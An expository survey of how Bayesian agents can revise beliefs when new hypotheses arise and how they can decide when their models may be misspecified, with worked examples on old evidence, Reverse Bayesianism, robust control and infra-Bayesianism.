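The probability of this result is $0.01^5=10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5=3.2\times10^{-4}$ for a careless one. If the inspector started with equal priors, her odds are now 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would infect all five dishes only about once in 3,000 visits, and this makes her think of another explanation. The strips may be contaminated, in which case they were certain to turn positive whatever she tested.

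Suppose that she would have given contamination a prior of 0.001 if she had thought of it before the meal, and would have split the rest equally between the two kitchens. Its posterior is then

$$\frac{0.001\times1}{0.001\times1+0.4995\times3.2\times10^{-4}+0.4995\times10^{-10}}\approx0.86$$

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful kitchen, good strips | 0.4995 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.00000004 |
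| Careless kitchen, good strips | 0.4995 | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.14 |
| Contaminated strips | 0.001 | 1 | 0.86 |

The exact prior doesn't matter much, since even a prior of 0.00016 would have made contamination about as probable as not. Wenmackers and Romeijn give all three hypotheses equal priors, so contamination becomes 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. They think the inspector can reasonably count the five results in favor of her new idea without ordering more dishes.

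Yet a strict Bayesian can't count the five results as evidence for contamination. The inspector had already conditioned on them when she thought of contamination, so she was certain of them, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. The best-known example is the orbit of Mercury, which drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts the drift. Most people think this supported Einstein's theory, although nobody had made a new observation.

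Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that the scientist does learn something new in such a case, namely that the theory implies the old data. Sprenger later developed an account along these lines. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to it, but point out that it assumes the scientist already had credences about the new theory. The inspector had no credences about contaminated strips, so she first has to add that hypothesis to the ones she considers.

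### The vocal agent and the silent agent

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two "open-minded" agents that can make room for a new hypothesis.

The vocal agent has a catch-all with a symbolic prior, $\tau$, and a symbolic likelihood, $L$. If the inspector is a vocal agent, she starts with a prior of $(1-\tau)/2$ for each kind of kitchen. When she thinks of contamination, she takes a prior $q$ for it out of the catch-all, which keeps the remainder $\tau'=\tau-q$ and gets a new unknown likelihood $L'$. The priors of the two old hypotheses don't change. She then works out the posteriors as if contamination had been on her list from the start:

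$$P(\text{contaminated}\mid x)=\frac{q}{q+\frac{1-\tau}{2}\left(3.2\times10^{-4}+10^{-10}\right)+\tau' L'}$$

The unknown denominator cancels when she compares two stated hypotheses. If $q$ is a thousandth of the prior on the three stated hypotheses, contamination is 6.3 times as probable as a careless kitchen, which is the ratio of 0.86 to 0.14 in the table.

The silent agent avoids the symbols by making every credence conditional on its current class. When it adds a hypothesis, it simply chooses a posterior $p$ for it and scales down the old ones to fit:

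$$P_{\text{new}}(h_i\mid x)=(1-p)\,P_{\text{old}}(h_i\mid x)$$

A silent inspector could set $p$ at 0.86 or at 0.2. The rule doesn't require her to look at the five strips when she chooses, so Wenmackers and Romeijn doubt whether old evidence plays any part in the choice.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid of the silent and vocal approaches. The agent is silent while its class of hypotheses stays the same, and vocal only while it adds a hypothesis. It gives the new hypothesis a prior after the fact, calculates the posterior from the old data, and becomes silent again. Old evidence can then support a new hypothesis. The five strips that pointed to a careless kitchen when there were two hypotheses count against it once there are three. The inspector's 0.86 is still conditional on her class, as Wenmackers and Romeijn accept.

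Adding a hypothesis after seeing the data risks counting the evidence twice. The inspector thought of contamination because of the five positives, and they may also have influenced the prior she now says she would have given it. She can guard against this by basing the prior on a figure that doesn't depend on her own experience, such as how often the manufacturer has recalled a batch of strips.

### When the new hypotheses never stop

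David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if an ordinary Bayesian agent's class includes the true hypothesis with a positive prior, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one under that hypothesis. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask whether open-minded agents have the same guarantee once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

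The usual Bayesian guarantees still apply if the proposals of new hypotheses eventually stop, because the agent is an ordinary Bayesian from the last addition onwards. But the agent isn't told when the latest hypothesis is the true one, so the proposals may continue.

The silent agent is easy to mislead. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent's class includes that hypothesis. Every so often, somebody proposes a hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to land tails, and the agent gives it a posterior of 0.3. Each time, the agent forecasts tails with a probability of at least 0.3, though the true probability is 0.1. If this happens infinitely often, its forecasts never converge to the true probability.

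One might expect the hybrid agent to do better if its catch-all has a definite prior, since it can then give only so much to new hypotheses. (If $\tau$ has no definite value, nothing limits the agent.) Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a definite prior isn't enough. With round numbers, their example goes like this:

1. The coin is fair. The agent has this hypothesis from the beginning, with a prior of 1/2, and the other 1/2 is in the catch-all.
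2. From time to time, somebody looks at the record and proposes a hypothesis that gives probability one to exactly the tosses so far. It forecasts heads with probability 0.9 on the next toss and 0.5 on every toss after that.
3. The agent gives each of these hypotheses half of what is left in the catch-all. The tenth one gets a prior of only 1/2,048.
4. Suppose 20 tosses have passed since the ninth proposal. Every older hypothesis, including the true one, gave those 20 tosses a probability of at most about $2^{-19}$, whereas the tenth gives them probability one. Its posterior is therefore more than 250 times that of all the older hypotheses together.
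5. The agent forecasts heads on the next toss with a probability of almost 0.9.

The next hypothesis has half the prior, but waiting one toss longer makes up for that, so the trick can be repeated forever. The agent forecasts most tosses correctly, but its mistakes never stop or get smaller.

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem doesn't help, even though the true hypothesis keeps its prior of 1/2 throughout, because the theorem is about an agent whose list of hypotheses was complete before the data arrived. For any such list, the agent may fail on some exceptional sequences of tosses, which together have probability zero. Here the list depends on the tosses, so whichever sequence comes up, somebody writes a list for which that sequence is one of the exceptions.

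Earman worried that later theories would start with too little credence to ever become probable. In this example the danger is the opposite, because a hypothesis written to fit the existing data can end up with most of the credence even if its prior is tiny.

### Giving no credit for the past

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the hybrid agent by changing how it scores a new hypothesis on old data. Whatever the hypothesis implies about the past, the agent credits it with the probabilities that the agent itself gave to the data at the time. If the agent forecast the first $t$ tosses with probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_t$, every hypothesis that joins after toss $t$ gets the likelihood

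$$P(x_1,\dots,x_t\mid h_{\text{new}})=f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_t$$

An agent can add a new hypothesis by treating it as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did. This idea comes from research on how to combine the advice of many forecasters, some of whom join late. The new hypothesis's posterior when it joins then equals its prior, and it can gain credence only by predicting later data better than the agent does. Every new hypothesis must take its prior from that of the catch-all, which has a definite value.

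In the coin example, the agent now adds the tenth hypothesis with a posterior of about 0.0005, which moves its forecast of heads from 0.5 to about 0.5002.

It isn't hard to see why this restores the guarantee. Let $p^*$ be the prior of the true hypothesis, including the catch-all in the total. New hypotheses can only take what the catch-all has left, so however many of them join,

$$\text{agent's probability for the data}\;\ge\;p^*\times\text{true probability of the data}$$

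where both sides count from the moment the true hypothesis joins. As in Massari's argument, this limits the agent's extra surprise to $-\log p^*$, which is 0.69 nats in the example. Forecasting 90% heads for a fair coin adds 0.51 nats of surprise on average, so the agent can expect to make fewer than two such mistakes in its whole life.

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, for any fixed way of choosing new hypotheses and priors in response to the data, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the truth with probability one. They suspect that its forecasts of the more distant future converge too, but have not proved it.

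### What the repair costs the inspector

Under this rule, the five positive strips don't raise the probability of the contamination hypothesis. Its prior and posterior are both 0.001 when it is added, so the inspector remains 99.9% sure that the kitchen is careless. She would have to order more food to change her mind. Each further positive strip multiplies the odds of contamination against a careless kitchen by five. If she repeats the whole experiment and gets another five positives, her credence in contamination rises to 0.76, which is still lower than the 0.86 she would have reached by counting the original results.

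The two-coin agent loses much less. Suppose it adds the fair-coin hypothesis after its 100 tosses, with a prior of 0.01. If the old tosses counted, the odds on a fair coin would be about 100 million to one. Under the repair, the odds start at 1 to 99, and about 21 more tosses of a fair coin, at 0.223 nats per toss, bring them to even.

The repair is therefore a bigger handicap when new data are harder to get. The inspector could test a strip in clean water, which would be easier than testing another five dishes and much more informative. But nobody can rerun the history of the planets, and an agent that followed the rule in 1915 would not have counted Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory.

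The repair also makes no distinction between the hypotheses that misled the hybrid agent, which copied out the record of tosses, and "the strips are contaminated", which the inspector could have written down before the meal. The prior could reflect this difference if it were halved for every bit needed to describe the hypothesis, much as in Solomonoff's mixture. A hypothesis that spells out 100 patternless tosses takes about 100 bits to describe, so its prior is about $2^{-100}$. This cancels the advantage it gains over the fair-coin hypothesis by giving those tosses probability one. The contamination hypothesis takes only a short sentence to describe, so it would keep most of its advantage. But somebody has to choose the description language before seeing the data.

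The agent can also be more careful about when it adds hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that scientists normally look for a new hypothesis only when the old ones fit badly, and they leave open how a test for bad fit would affect convergence. A running bet against the whole class would be a suitable test. Suppose the agent accepts a new hypothesis only after such a bet has multiplied its stake by 20, and then starts a new bet on later data. Once the true hypothesis is in the class, the probability that the new bet ever multiplies its stake by 20 is at most 1/20. The probability of two more additions is at most 1/400, and of three at most 1/8,000, so the additions eventually stop with probability one. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth in its class, and its forecasts converge even if it gave every new hypothesis full credit for old data.

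The inspector would pass this test. A rival hypothesis on which all infection rates are equally probable gives five positives a probability of 1/6. A bet on it against her better hypothesis pays about 520 units, so she may add contamination and count the five strips in its favor. The weakness of this approach is that an agent whose hypotheses are all false may never find a bet that exposes this, and would then reject the true hypothesis when somebody proposed it.

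### Keeping the old ratios fixed

The vocal and silent agents agree on what happens to the old hypotheses. Each loses the same fraction of its credence, so the ratios between them stay as they were. After the inspector adds contamination, a careless kitchen with good strips is still 3.2 million times as probable as a careful kitchen with good strips. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule of this kind in 2013 and named it Reverse Bayesianism. If $A$ and $B$ are two incompatible possibilities that the agent had already considered, and $P^+$ is its credence after it thinks of something new, then

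$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The rule is appealing because the agent has learned nothing about $A$ or $B$, only that the list was too short. It also resembles ordinary conditioning, in which the remaining hypotheses keep their probability ratios when the agent rules out others. Here the agent adds hypotheses instead of removing them.

The choice of $A$ and $B$ matters a great deal. The inspector wants to know whether the kitchen is careless. While she trusted the strips, "the kitchen is careless" and "the kitchen is careless and the strips are good" were the same to her, but now she has to distinguish them. Contaminated strips are no evidence about the kitchen, so if the strips are contaminated, the kitchen is as likely to be careful as careless, just as it was before the meal. Her credence that the kitchen is careless is therefore $0.14+0.86/2=0.57$, and the odds have fallen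 from 3.2 million to one to about 1.3 to one. If she had kept the old ratio between careless and careful kitchens, she would have closed the restaurant on worthless evidence.

Steele and Stefánsson give everyday examples with the same result in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In one, your partner tells you she is working late, but then you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now have less reason to think that they are having an affair rather than that they are just warm friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of those two possibilities should change.

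One could defend the rule by splitting the change into two steps. First you think of the party, which leaves the old ratios fixed, and then you learn something further that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be a strange kind of learning, since nothing happens in it. They also reject the suggestion that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party. Such a change in meaning would save the rule, but we could then infer very little from the rule about the beliefs people actually have.

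### The other tenant and the other side of the coin

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, uses a pair of examples to argue that no purely formal restriction can determine which ratios the agent should keep.

In one example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. You hear singing from the shower and give credence 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you keep all the old ratios between your credences, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must still be equally likely, so the other tenant gets zero credence. Applying this rule only to incompatible possibilities gives the same result, because "the landlord is singing" must still be as likely as "Bob is singing" and as likely as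 "a tenant is singing".

In a 2019 manuscript that Mahtani discusses, Steele and Stefánsson keep the ratio between the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ only if the new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison. New possibilities count as irrelevant if they are incompatible with both $A$ and $B$, or if supposing them true would leave the ratio unchanged. The rule works well for the singer example. If the singer is the other tenant, it is neither Bob nor the landlord, so those two stay equally probable, but the ratio between the landlord and the tenants as a group may change. You could end up with 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

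In her other example, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. You then realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This has the same logical structure as the flat example, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob and Stonehenge in place of the other tenant. The restricted rule therefore keeps your credences in heads and the lion equal. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, heads drops to 0.4, and you now think that a fair coin is more likely to land tails because of what might be engraved on it. Clearly, heads should stay at 0.5, and the credence for Stonehenge should come only from the lion.

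Your original credences and the logical relations were the same in both examples, but the right responses differ because you had different reasons for the original 0.5. You gave heads 0.5 because a fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, and the engravings don't change that. You gave the landlord 0.5 because he was one of two people who might have been singing, and now there may be three.

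Mahtani concludes that you already had some attitude to the new possibility before you consciously thought of it. Suppose you are visiting Bob and his landlord, and you hear that there is another tenant. You won't be very surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared housing, but you will be astonished if they are close friends whom you have visited many times. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so she argues that something else in your mind must explain the difference, and that it also guides how your credences should change. She says only a little about how to turn this into a rule, and she leaves open whether it applies to radically new concepts, which a scientific revolution may require.

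### Do the arguments for conditioning settle it?

Philosophers have several arguments that a rational agent must respond to new evidence by conditioning. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew applies six of them to an agent who becomes aware of new possibilities. In that case, they lead to three different rules.

One group of arguments says that an agent should choose the plan for changing its beliefs that it expects to work best. To calculate this, the agent needs to know what it would come to believe in each possible state of the world. The states it can describe don't specify which new ideas it will have, so the calculation can't start, and the argument places no limits on the agent at all. Pettigrew calls this result "Anything Goes". (An agent can't even plan consciously for a particular new idea, because as soon as it considers the idea, it has had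 it.)

Another group of arguments supports the rule that an agent's present credences should be an average of the credences it might later adopt. An agent that breaks this rule will accept some set of bets, some now and some later, that together are certain to lose money. The rule excludes very little. Pettigrew imagines someone who is evenly divided on whether her friend Jan is on the left or the right. She plans to become more confident that Jan is on the right if she learns to distinguish socialists from communists, and more confident by the same amount that Jan is on the left if she learns to distinguish two kinds of conservative. The plan makes no sense, but the rule permits it because her present credence is an average of the two she might adopt.

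The remaining rule, Conservatism, is much too strict because it requires the agent to keep its old credences unchanged. The inspector's credences in the two kinds of kitchen already add up to one, so she would have to give contamination a credence of zero.

Pettigrew also gives a counterexample to Reverse Bayesianism that doesn't depend on overlapping descriptions. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably decide that you would have given all four positions 1/4 if you had known about them from the start. Jan is now twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although the two used to be equally likely. This example is less convincing than the coin example, because if dividing a position in two is enough to raise its probability, anyone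 can make a position more probable by inventing subdivisions. But it is hard to say that you made a mistake by moving to 1/4, since your original thirds only reflected how many positions you had heard of.

He concludes that rationality restricts our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. That seems right, and it means that no theorem requires the inspector to choose a prior of 0.001. Her evidence still limits how much the choice matters, since any prior between 0.001 and 1/3 gives contamination a posterior of at least 0.86.

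### Deciding what the old hypotheses were

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks that Mahtani's examples show that Reverse Bayesianism is incomplete rather than wrong. Before an agent can keep the ratio between two old possibilities, it has to decide which of its new possibilities they correspond to. He calls this step awareness revision and separates it from belief extension, in which the agent assigns its new credences. Once the agent has matched the old possibilities to new ones, a reformulated Reverse Bayesianism can handle both the flat and the coin examples.

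In the flat example, you could match your old hypothesis that a tenant was singing with the new hypothesis that Bob is. Keeping the ratio then makes Bob and the landlord equally probable and leaves some probability for the other tenant. In the coin example, you could match the old lion hypothesis with tails in general, which keeps heads at 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 between the lion and Stonehenge.

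His model doesn't determine how to do the matching. He suggests doing it conservatively, so that the agent keeps any earlier reasoning about its possibilities that the new idea doesn't affect, and he works this out only for a special case. The agent still has to make the judgment that no formal rule could make for Mahtani's examples, but it now makes that judgment before the calculation and can examine it.

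When each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution, it is usually easy to match the old hypotheses to the new ones. The inspector's old hypothesis gave each strip a 20% chance of turning positive. This must be the hypothesis of a careless kitchen with good strips, because contaminated strips would turn positive every time. She should therefore preserve the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses with good strips. Matching is harder when the agent's decisions depend on a description such as "the kitchen is careless", which now fits more than one hypothesis.

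## Choosing actions when no hypothesis is trusted

An agent may see that its hypotheses fit the data badly but be unable to think of a better one, and it still has to act. A Bayesian agent normally picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average payoff weighted by its credences. If all its hypotheses are false, that average can be badly wrong. Economists and AI researchers have proposed decision rules that let the agent keep using its hypotheses while relying on them less.

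### An opponent who can distort the hypothesis

Suppose that before every toss, the two-coin agent can buy a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The agent then gains 0.3 on heads and loses 0.7 on tails. If it is sure that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, it expects to gain $0.8\times0.3-0.2\times0.7=0.10$ and buys the ticket. If the coin is fair, the agent loses 0.20 per toss on average.

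Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who fears that the data come from a distorted version of her model. She imagines an opponent who can replace her hypothesis $h$ with any other distribution $q$ in order to hurt her, but who has to pay for the distortion. The price is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the value of an action with payoff $u$ is

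$$V=\min_q\left\{E_q[u]+\frac1k\,KL(q\,\|\,h)\right\}$$

The number $k$ measures her fear of misspecification. A larger $k$ reduces the opponent's penalty for distortions. It makes sense to base the penalty on the divergence, because the divergence is the average evidence per observation that she would collect against $h$ if $q$ were true. The penalty is therefore small for a distortion that the data would hardly reveal and large for an obvious one.

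She doesn't need to search through all the possible distortions. For any $q$, the quantity in braces equals

$$-\frac1k\log E_h\!\left[e^{-ku}\right]+\frac1k\,KL(q\,\|\,q^*),\qquad q^*(x)=\frac{h(x)\,e^{-ku(x)}}{E_h[e^{-ku}]}$$

The last divergence is zero when $q=q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the opponent's best choice is $q^*$, which makes bad outcomes more probable and good outcomes less probable. The value of the action is therefore the first term, $-\frac1k\log E_h[e^{-ku}]$. For the ticket, if $h$ assigns heads a probability of 0.8, the calculation is as follows.

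| Fear $k$ | Opponent's probability of heads | Value of the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.005 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.38 |
| Very large | Close to 0 | −0.70 |

An agent with $k=1$ narrowly prefers to buy the ticket. One with $k=2$ declines it, and so avoids the loss on the fair coin even though its hypotheses don't include a fair coin.

The same formula describes an agent that trusts its hypothesis completely but dislikes risk, with a utility of $-e^{-ku}$ for a payoff of $u$. An observer couldn't tell this agent from one that fears misspecification just by watching them buy and decline tickets on a single known hypothesis. But the two should respond differently to evidence that the hypothesis fits well, which is a reason to fear misspecification less but not a reason to dislike risk less.

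### How much fear is reasonable?

The formula doesn't determine $k$. Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) list it as a "free parameter". The slides also describe a version in which the opponent faces no penalty but has to stay within a fixed divergence from the hypothesis, and the free parameter is the size of that limit. A limit of only 0.028 nats per toss lets the opponent lower the probability of heads from 0.8 to 0.7, where the ticket is worth nothing.

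The right $k$ also depends on the stakes. An agent with $k=0.2$ values one ticket at +0.08 but ten tickets on the same toss at −1.1, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect on its choice as multiplying $k$ by ten. It may be sensible to trust a doubtful hypothesis only with small sums, but this dependence on stakes means that nobody can tell whether $k=0.2$ is cautious or bold without knowing the units of the payoffs.

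Some economists set $k$ by how easily a statistical test could tell the hypothesis apart from the distribution the opponent would choose. At $k=1$, the agent guards against a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses, a likelihood-ratio test would confuse that coin with an 80% coin only about 1% of the time, so if those tosses had fitted the 80% hypothesis well, $k=1$ would make the agent too cautious. After only ten tosses, the same caution would be much more reasonable.

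### Doubt among hypotheses and doubt about the class

An agent may not know which of its hypotheses is best, and it may also suspect that they are all false. Hansen and Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) describes a decision maker with both doubts. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* treats the first as doubt about the prior over a family of models and the second as doubt about the likelihoods.

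Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give each doubt its own place in the formula. They call the hypotheses in the class structured models, meaning that somebody has a substantive reason for proposing each one. All other distributions are unstructured models. Nobody has a reason to propose those, and the agent uses them only to check how badly a decision could turn out. An action is then worth

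$$V=\min_{h}\;\min_q\left\{E_q[u]+\frac1k\,KL(q\,\|\,h)\right\}$$

The minimum over $h$ handles the doubt about which hypothesis is best, and the minimum over $q$ handles the doubt about the whole class.

If $k$ is close to zero, the opponent can't introduce any distortion, and the agent assumes the worst hypothesis in its class. Economists call this rule maxmin. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues classify an agent that follows it as "misspecification neutral" because the agent never considers hypotheses outside its class, even though the rule has a reputation for extreme caution. For example, the two-coin agent's worse hypothesis for the ticket is 0.8, under which the ticket is worth +0.10, so under maxmin the agent would keep buying tickets on a fair coin forever.

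The criterion follows from conditions on two rankings of the available actions. One contains only the comparisons that the agent could defend to somebody else, so it may leave some pairs unranked. The other governs what the agent does, so it must rank every pair. In the defensible ranking, one action ranks above another only if it is better under every hypothesis, after allowing for the opponent. With $k=1$, the ticket is worth +0.005 under the 0.8 hypothesis and +0.14 under the 0.9 hypothesis, so the agent can defend buying it. With $k=2$, it is worth −0.11 under the first and +0.05 under the second, so the defensible ranking doesn't order buying and declining. A condition called caution then requires the agent to take the sure option unless it can defend the uncertain one, so it declines the ticket.

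Caution is the easiest condition to dispute, because a single pessimistic hypothesis can make the agent reject an action even if the agent gives that hypothesis very little credence. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also give versions without caution, including one in which the agent averages the robust values using its credences. In that version, with $k=2$ and equal credences, the ticket is worth −0.03, and the agent would buy it if its credence in 0.9 were above about 0.68. They interpret these credences as the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis best fits the truth. Under the same interpretation, the agent with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 was far too confident.

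Fear of misspecification can stop an agent from betting, but it can't always make the agent bet the other way. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that with this kind of penalty, an agent still prefers to bet on whichever event is more probable under all its hypotheses. If the two-coin agent had to bet on heads or tails at the same price, it would choose heads for every value of $k$, even after a thousand tails in a row.

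### Letting the record set the fear

Any fixed $k$ is wrong for some coins. With $k=2$, the agent declines the ticket even if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and gives up 0.10 per toss forever. With $k=1$, it buys the ticket even if the coin is fair. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) proposes an agent whose fear depends on how badly its hypothesis class has fitted the data so far.

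The agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule as usual and averages the robust values:

$$V=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\min_q\left\{E_q[u]+\frac1{k_t}\,KL(q\,\|\,h)\right\}$$

After $t$ observations, it sets its fear using the likelihood ratio between the best distribution in some wider set of alternatives and the best hypothesis in its class:

$$k_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\max_{q}P(x\mid q)}{\max_{h}P(x\mid h)}$$

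The constant $c$ controls how strongly the agent reacts to misfit. For a coin, the alternatives could be all possible biases.

If $c=0.1$ and 50 of 100 tosses land heads, the best alternative is a fair coin, which fits the tosses better than the 0.8 hypothesis by 22.3 nats, or 0.223 nats per toss. The agent's fear is therefore about 2.2, the ticket is worth −0.14, and the agent declines it. With 80 heads, no alternative would have fit better than the 0.8 hypothesis, so the fear would have been zero and the agent would have bought the ticket. The fear is less reliable after only a few tosses. A coin with an 80% chance of heads gives five or fewer heads in ten tosses about 3% of the time, and the agent then stops buying until the record improves.

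Because the rule divides by the number of observations, it responds to the size of the misfit, not the strength of the evidence. If the agent's hypothesis is that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, then with $c=0.1$ the agent's fear settles at only 0.00002, and it keeps using the hypothesis. Under this rule, the agent never has to decide whether to abandon its prior entirely.

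### What the rule guarantees

Lanzani gives an example of how ignoring misfit can hurt an agent. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and staying out yields 0. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent's only hypotheses are that this probability is 0.9 or 0.4. The second is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.08 nats compared with 0.31 for the first, so an ordinary Bayesian becomes sure of it. The agent then bets on tails, expecting to win 0.2 per toss on average, but loses 0.2.

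With Lanzani's rule, the agent's fear settles at $0.081/c$. Under the 0.4 hypothesis, a bet on tails has a negative robust value once the fear exceeds $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If $c$ is below 0.2, the agent therefore eventually stops betting and loses nothing more. It never learns to bet on heads, which would win 0.2 per toss on average.

The general theorem has two parts. For any decision problem and any small margin, there is some $c$ for which the agent's long-run average payoff meets two conditions:

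- It is never below what the agent could guarantee against every possible outcome, except by the margin. In the example, that guarantee is the zero from staying out.
- If some hypothesis in the class is close enough to the truth, the agent loses almost nothing by being fearful. It can still fall into the traps that catch a Bayesian whose class is well-specified, such as never trying an action that would have turned out well.

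Lanzani also shows that any rule systematically stricter or more lenient than this one fails one of the two conditions in some decision problems. If an agent divides the log-likelihood ratio by $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$ and its class is even slightly false, its fear grows without limit, and it eventually assumes the worst outcome that its hypotheses don't rule out. An agent that divides by $t^2$ eventually loses its fear. If its behavior settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as an ordinary Bayesian's does. If the behavior of the agent that divides by $t$ settles down, it settles on the best robust response to the hypotheses nearest the truth, with a fear equal to their divergence from the truth divided by $c$.

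The constant $c$ still needs a justification, and no single value suits every problem. If the two-coin agent used $c=0.001$ and the coin landed heads 78% of the time, its fear would settle at about 1.2 and it would decline the ticket, though buying would earn it 0.08 per toss. Lanzani accepts that how much misspecification matters depends on context. He connects the approach to Savage's advice to reason inside a simplified "small world" while remembering that the description is incomplete.

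The wider set of alternatives can also miss the truth. Lanzani assumes that the result of an action has the same probabilities every time the agent takes it, whatever happened before. The coin that repeats tails, tails, heads, heads breaks this assumption. If the class and the alternatives both consist of every possible bias, the likelihood ratio is always one and the agent's fear is always zero, unless somebody adds alternatives that allow for patterns.

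### Cycles, taxes and auctions

An agent whose fear that its models are wrong depends on the data may never settle on one action, because its actions affect the data. Lanzani's example is a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. Its models don't account for aggressive policy making inflation more variable. While the bank is conservative, its models fit well, so its fear fades and it becomes aggressive. Then the models fit badly, the fear returns, and the bank becomes conservative again. For small enough $c$, neither policy is stable by itself. The bank is aggressive more of the time if inflation does more to reduce unemployment. Lanzani suggests this as an explanation for the cycles that Sargent documented in actual monetary policy.

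In another example, fear corrects a mistake about taxes. A worker can earn 1 or 2. The average tax rate is 1/4 on an income of 1 and 1/2 on an income of 2, and earning 2 takes extra effort worth 0.4. Earning 1 therefore leaves her with 0.75 and earning 2 leaves her with 0.6. But she assumes that the rate is the same at every income. Once she earns 2 and sees a rate of 1/2, she concludes that earning 1 would leave her only 0.5, so she keeps working too hard. Her actual tax rate also varies randomly around its average, with variance 1, while she assumes variance 2. This gives a misfit of about 0.1 nats. With $c=0.1$, her fear is about 1, which makes the larger and more uncertain tax bill unattractive, and she goes back to earning 1. (Lanzani prints $c=10$, but her fear would then be too small to change her choice.)

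Lanzani compares this with a survey by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which about 40% of people had beliefs that matched this mistake but 20% fewer acted on it. That fits the theory, though people could have other reasons for not acting on it. A weakness of the example is that the worker's fear comes entirely from her wrong assumption about the variance, because she is exactly right about the average tax rate at the income she has chosen. If she had assumed the right variance, her model would have fitted perfectly, and she would have gone on working too hard without any fear. As with the agent that only tossed coin A, a measure of misfit can't detect a mistake about actions the agent doesn't take.

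An agent's fear that its hypotheses are false can also make a bias worse. In an example from Lanzani, a buyer wrongly believes that the seller's asking price is unrelated to the quality of the goods. Sellers ask more for better goods, so a higher bid would get her better quality on average. She doesn't know this, so she bids too low. But she does notice some connection between price and quality that her model can't explain, which makes her fear that the model is wrong. A bid of zero has a guaranteed payoff, so this fear pushes her bids even further below the best one. A robust agent avoids actions whose payoffs look uncertain under its hypotheses, but the hypotheses may be wrong about something else.

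### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Hansen, Sargent and Lanzani all start from complete hypotheses and then allow for errors in them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, instead lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so it doesn't have to give every outcome a single probability. The agent makes no claim about which distribution in the set is right, or even that the same one is right every time.

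The idea of representing beliefs by sets of probability distributions is older. Philosophers and statisticians call such a set a credal set if it is closed and contains every mixture of its members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the idea with a ball drawn from an urn. Suppose a bet pays 100 if the ball is red. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of 0.5 will pay up to 50 for the bet. An agent that knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6 assumes the worst case, 0.3, so it will pay up to 30.

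*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting example to show what the sets are for. Two yes-or-no questions are each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one and offers Bob, a Bayesian, a bet on it. Bob wins 1.1 if he answers correctly and loses 1 if he doesn't. He thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows both answers and can predict Bob's guesses, so it Picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and his average payoff is $\frac14\times1.1-\frac34\times1=-0.475$.

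Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks that the four combinations of answers are equally likely, but she leaves open how Omega's choice depends on them. Her hypothesis is the set of all distributions that fit this description. For any pair of guesses, she gets −0.475 under the worst distribution in the set. Refusing to bet gets her 0 under every distribution, so she refuses.

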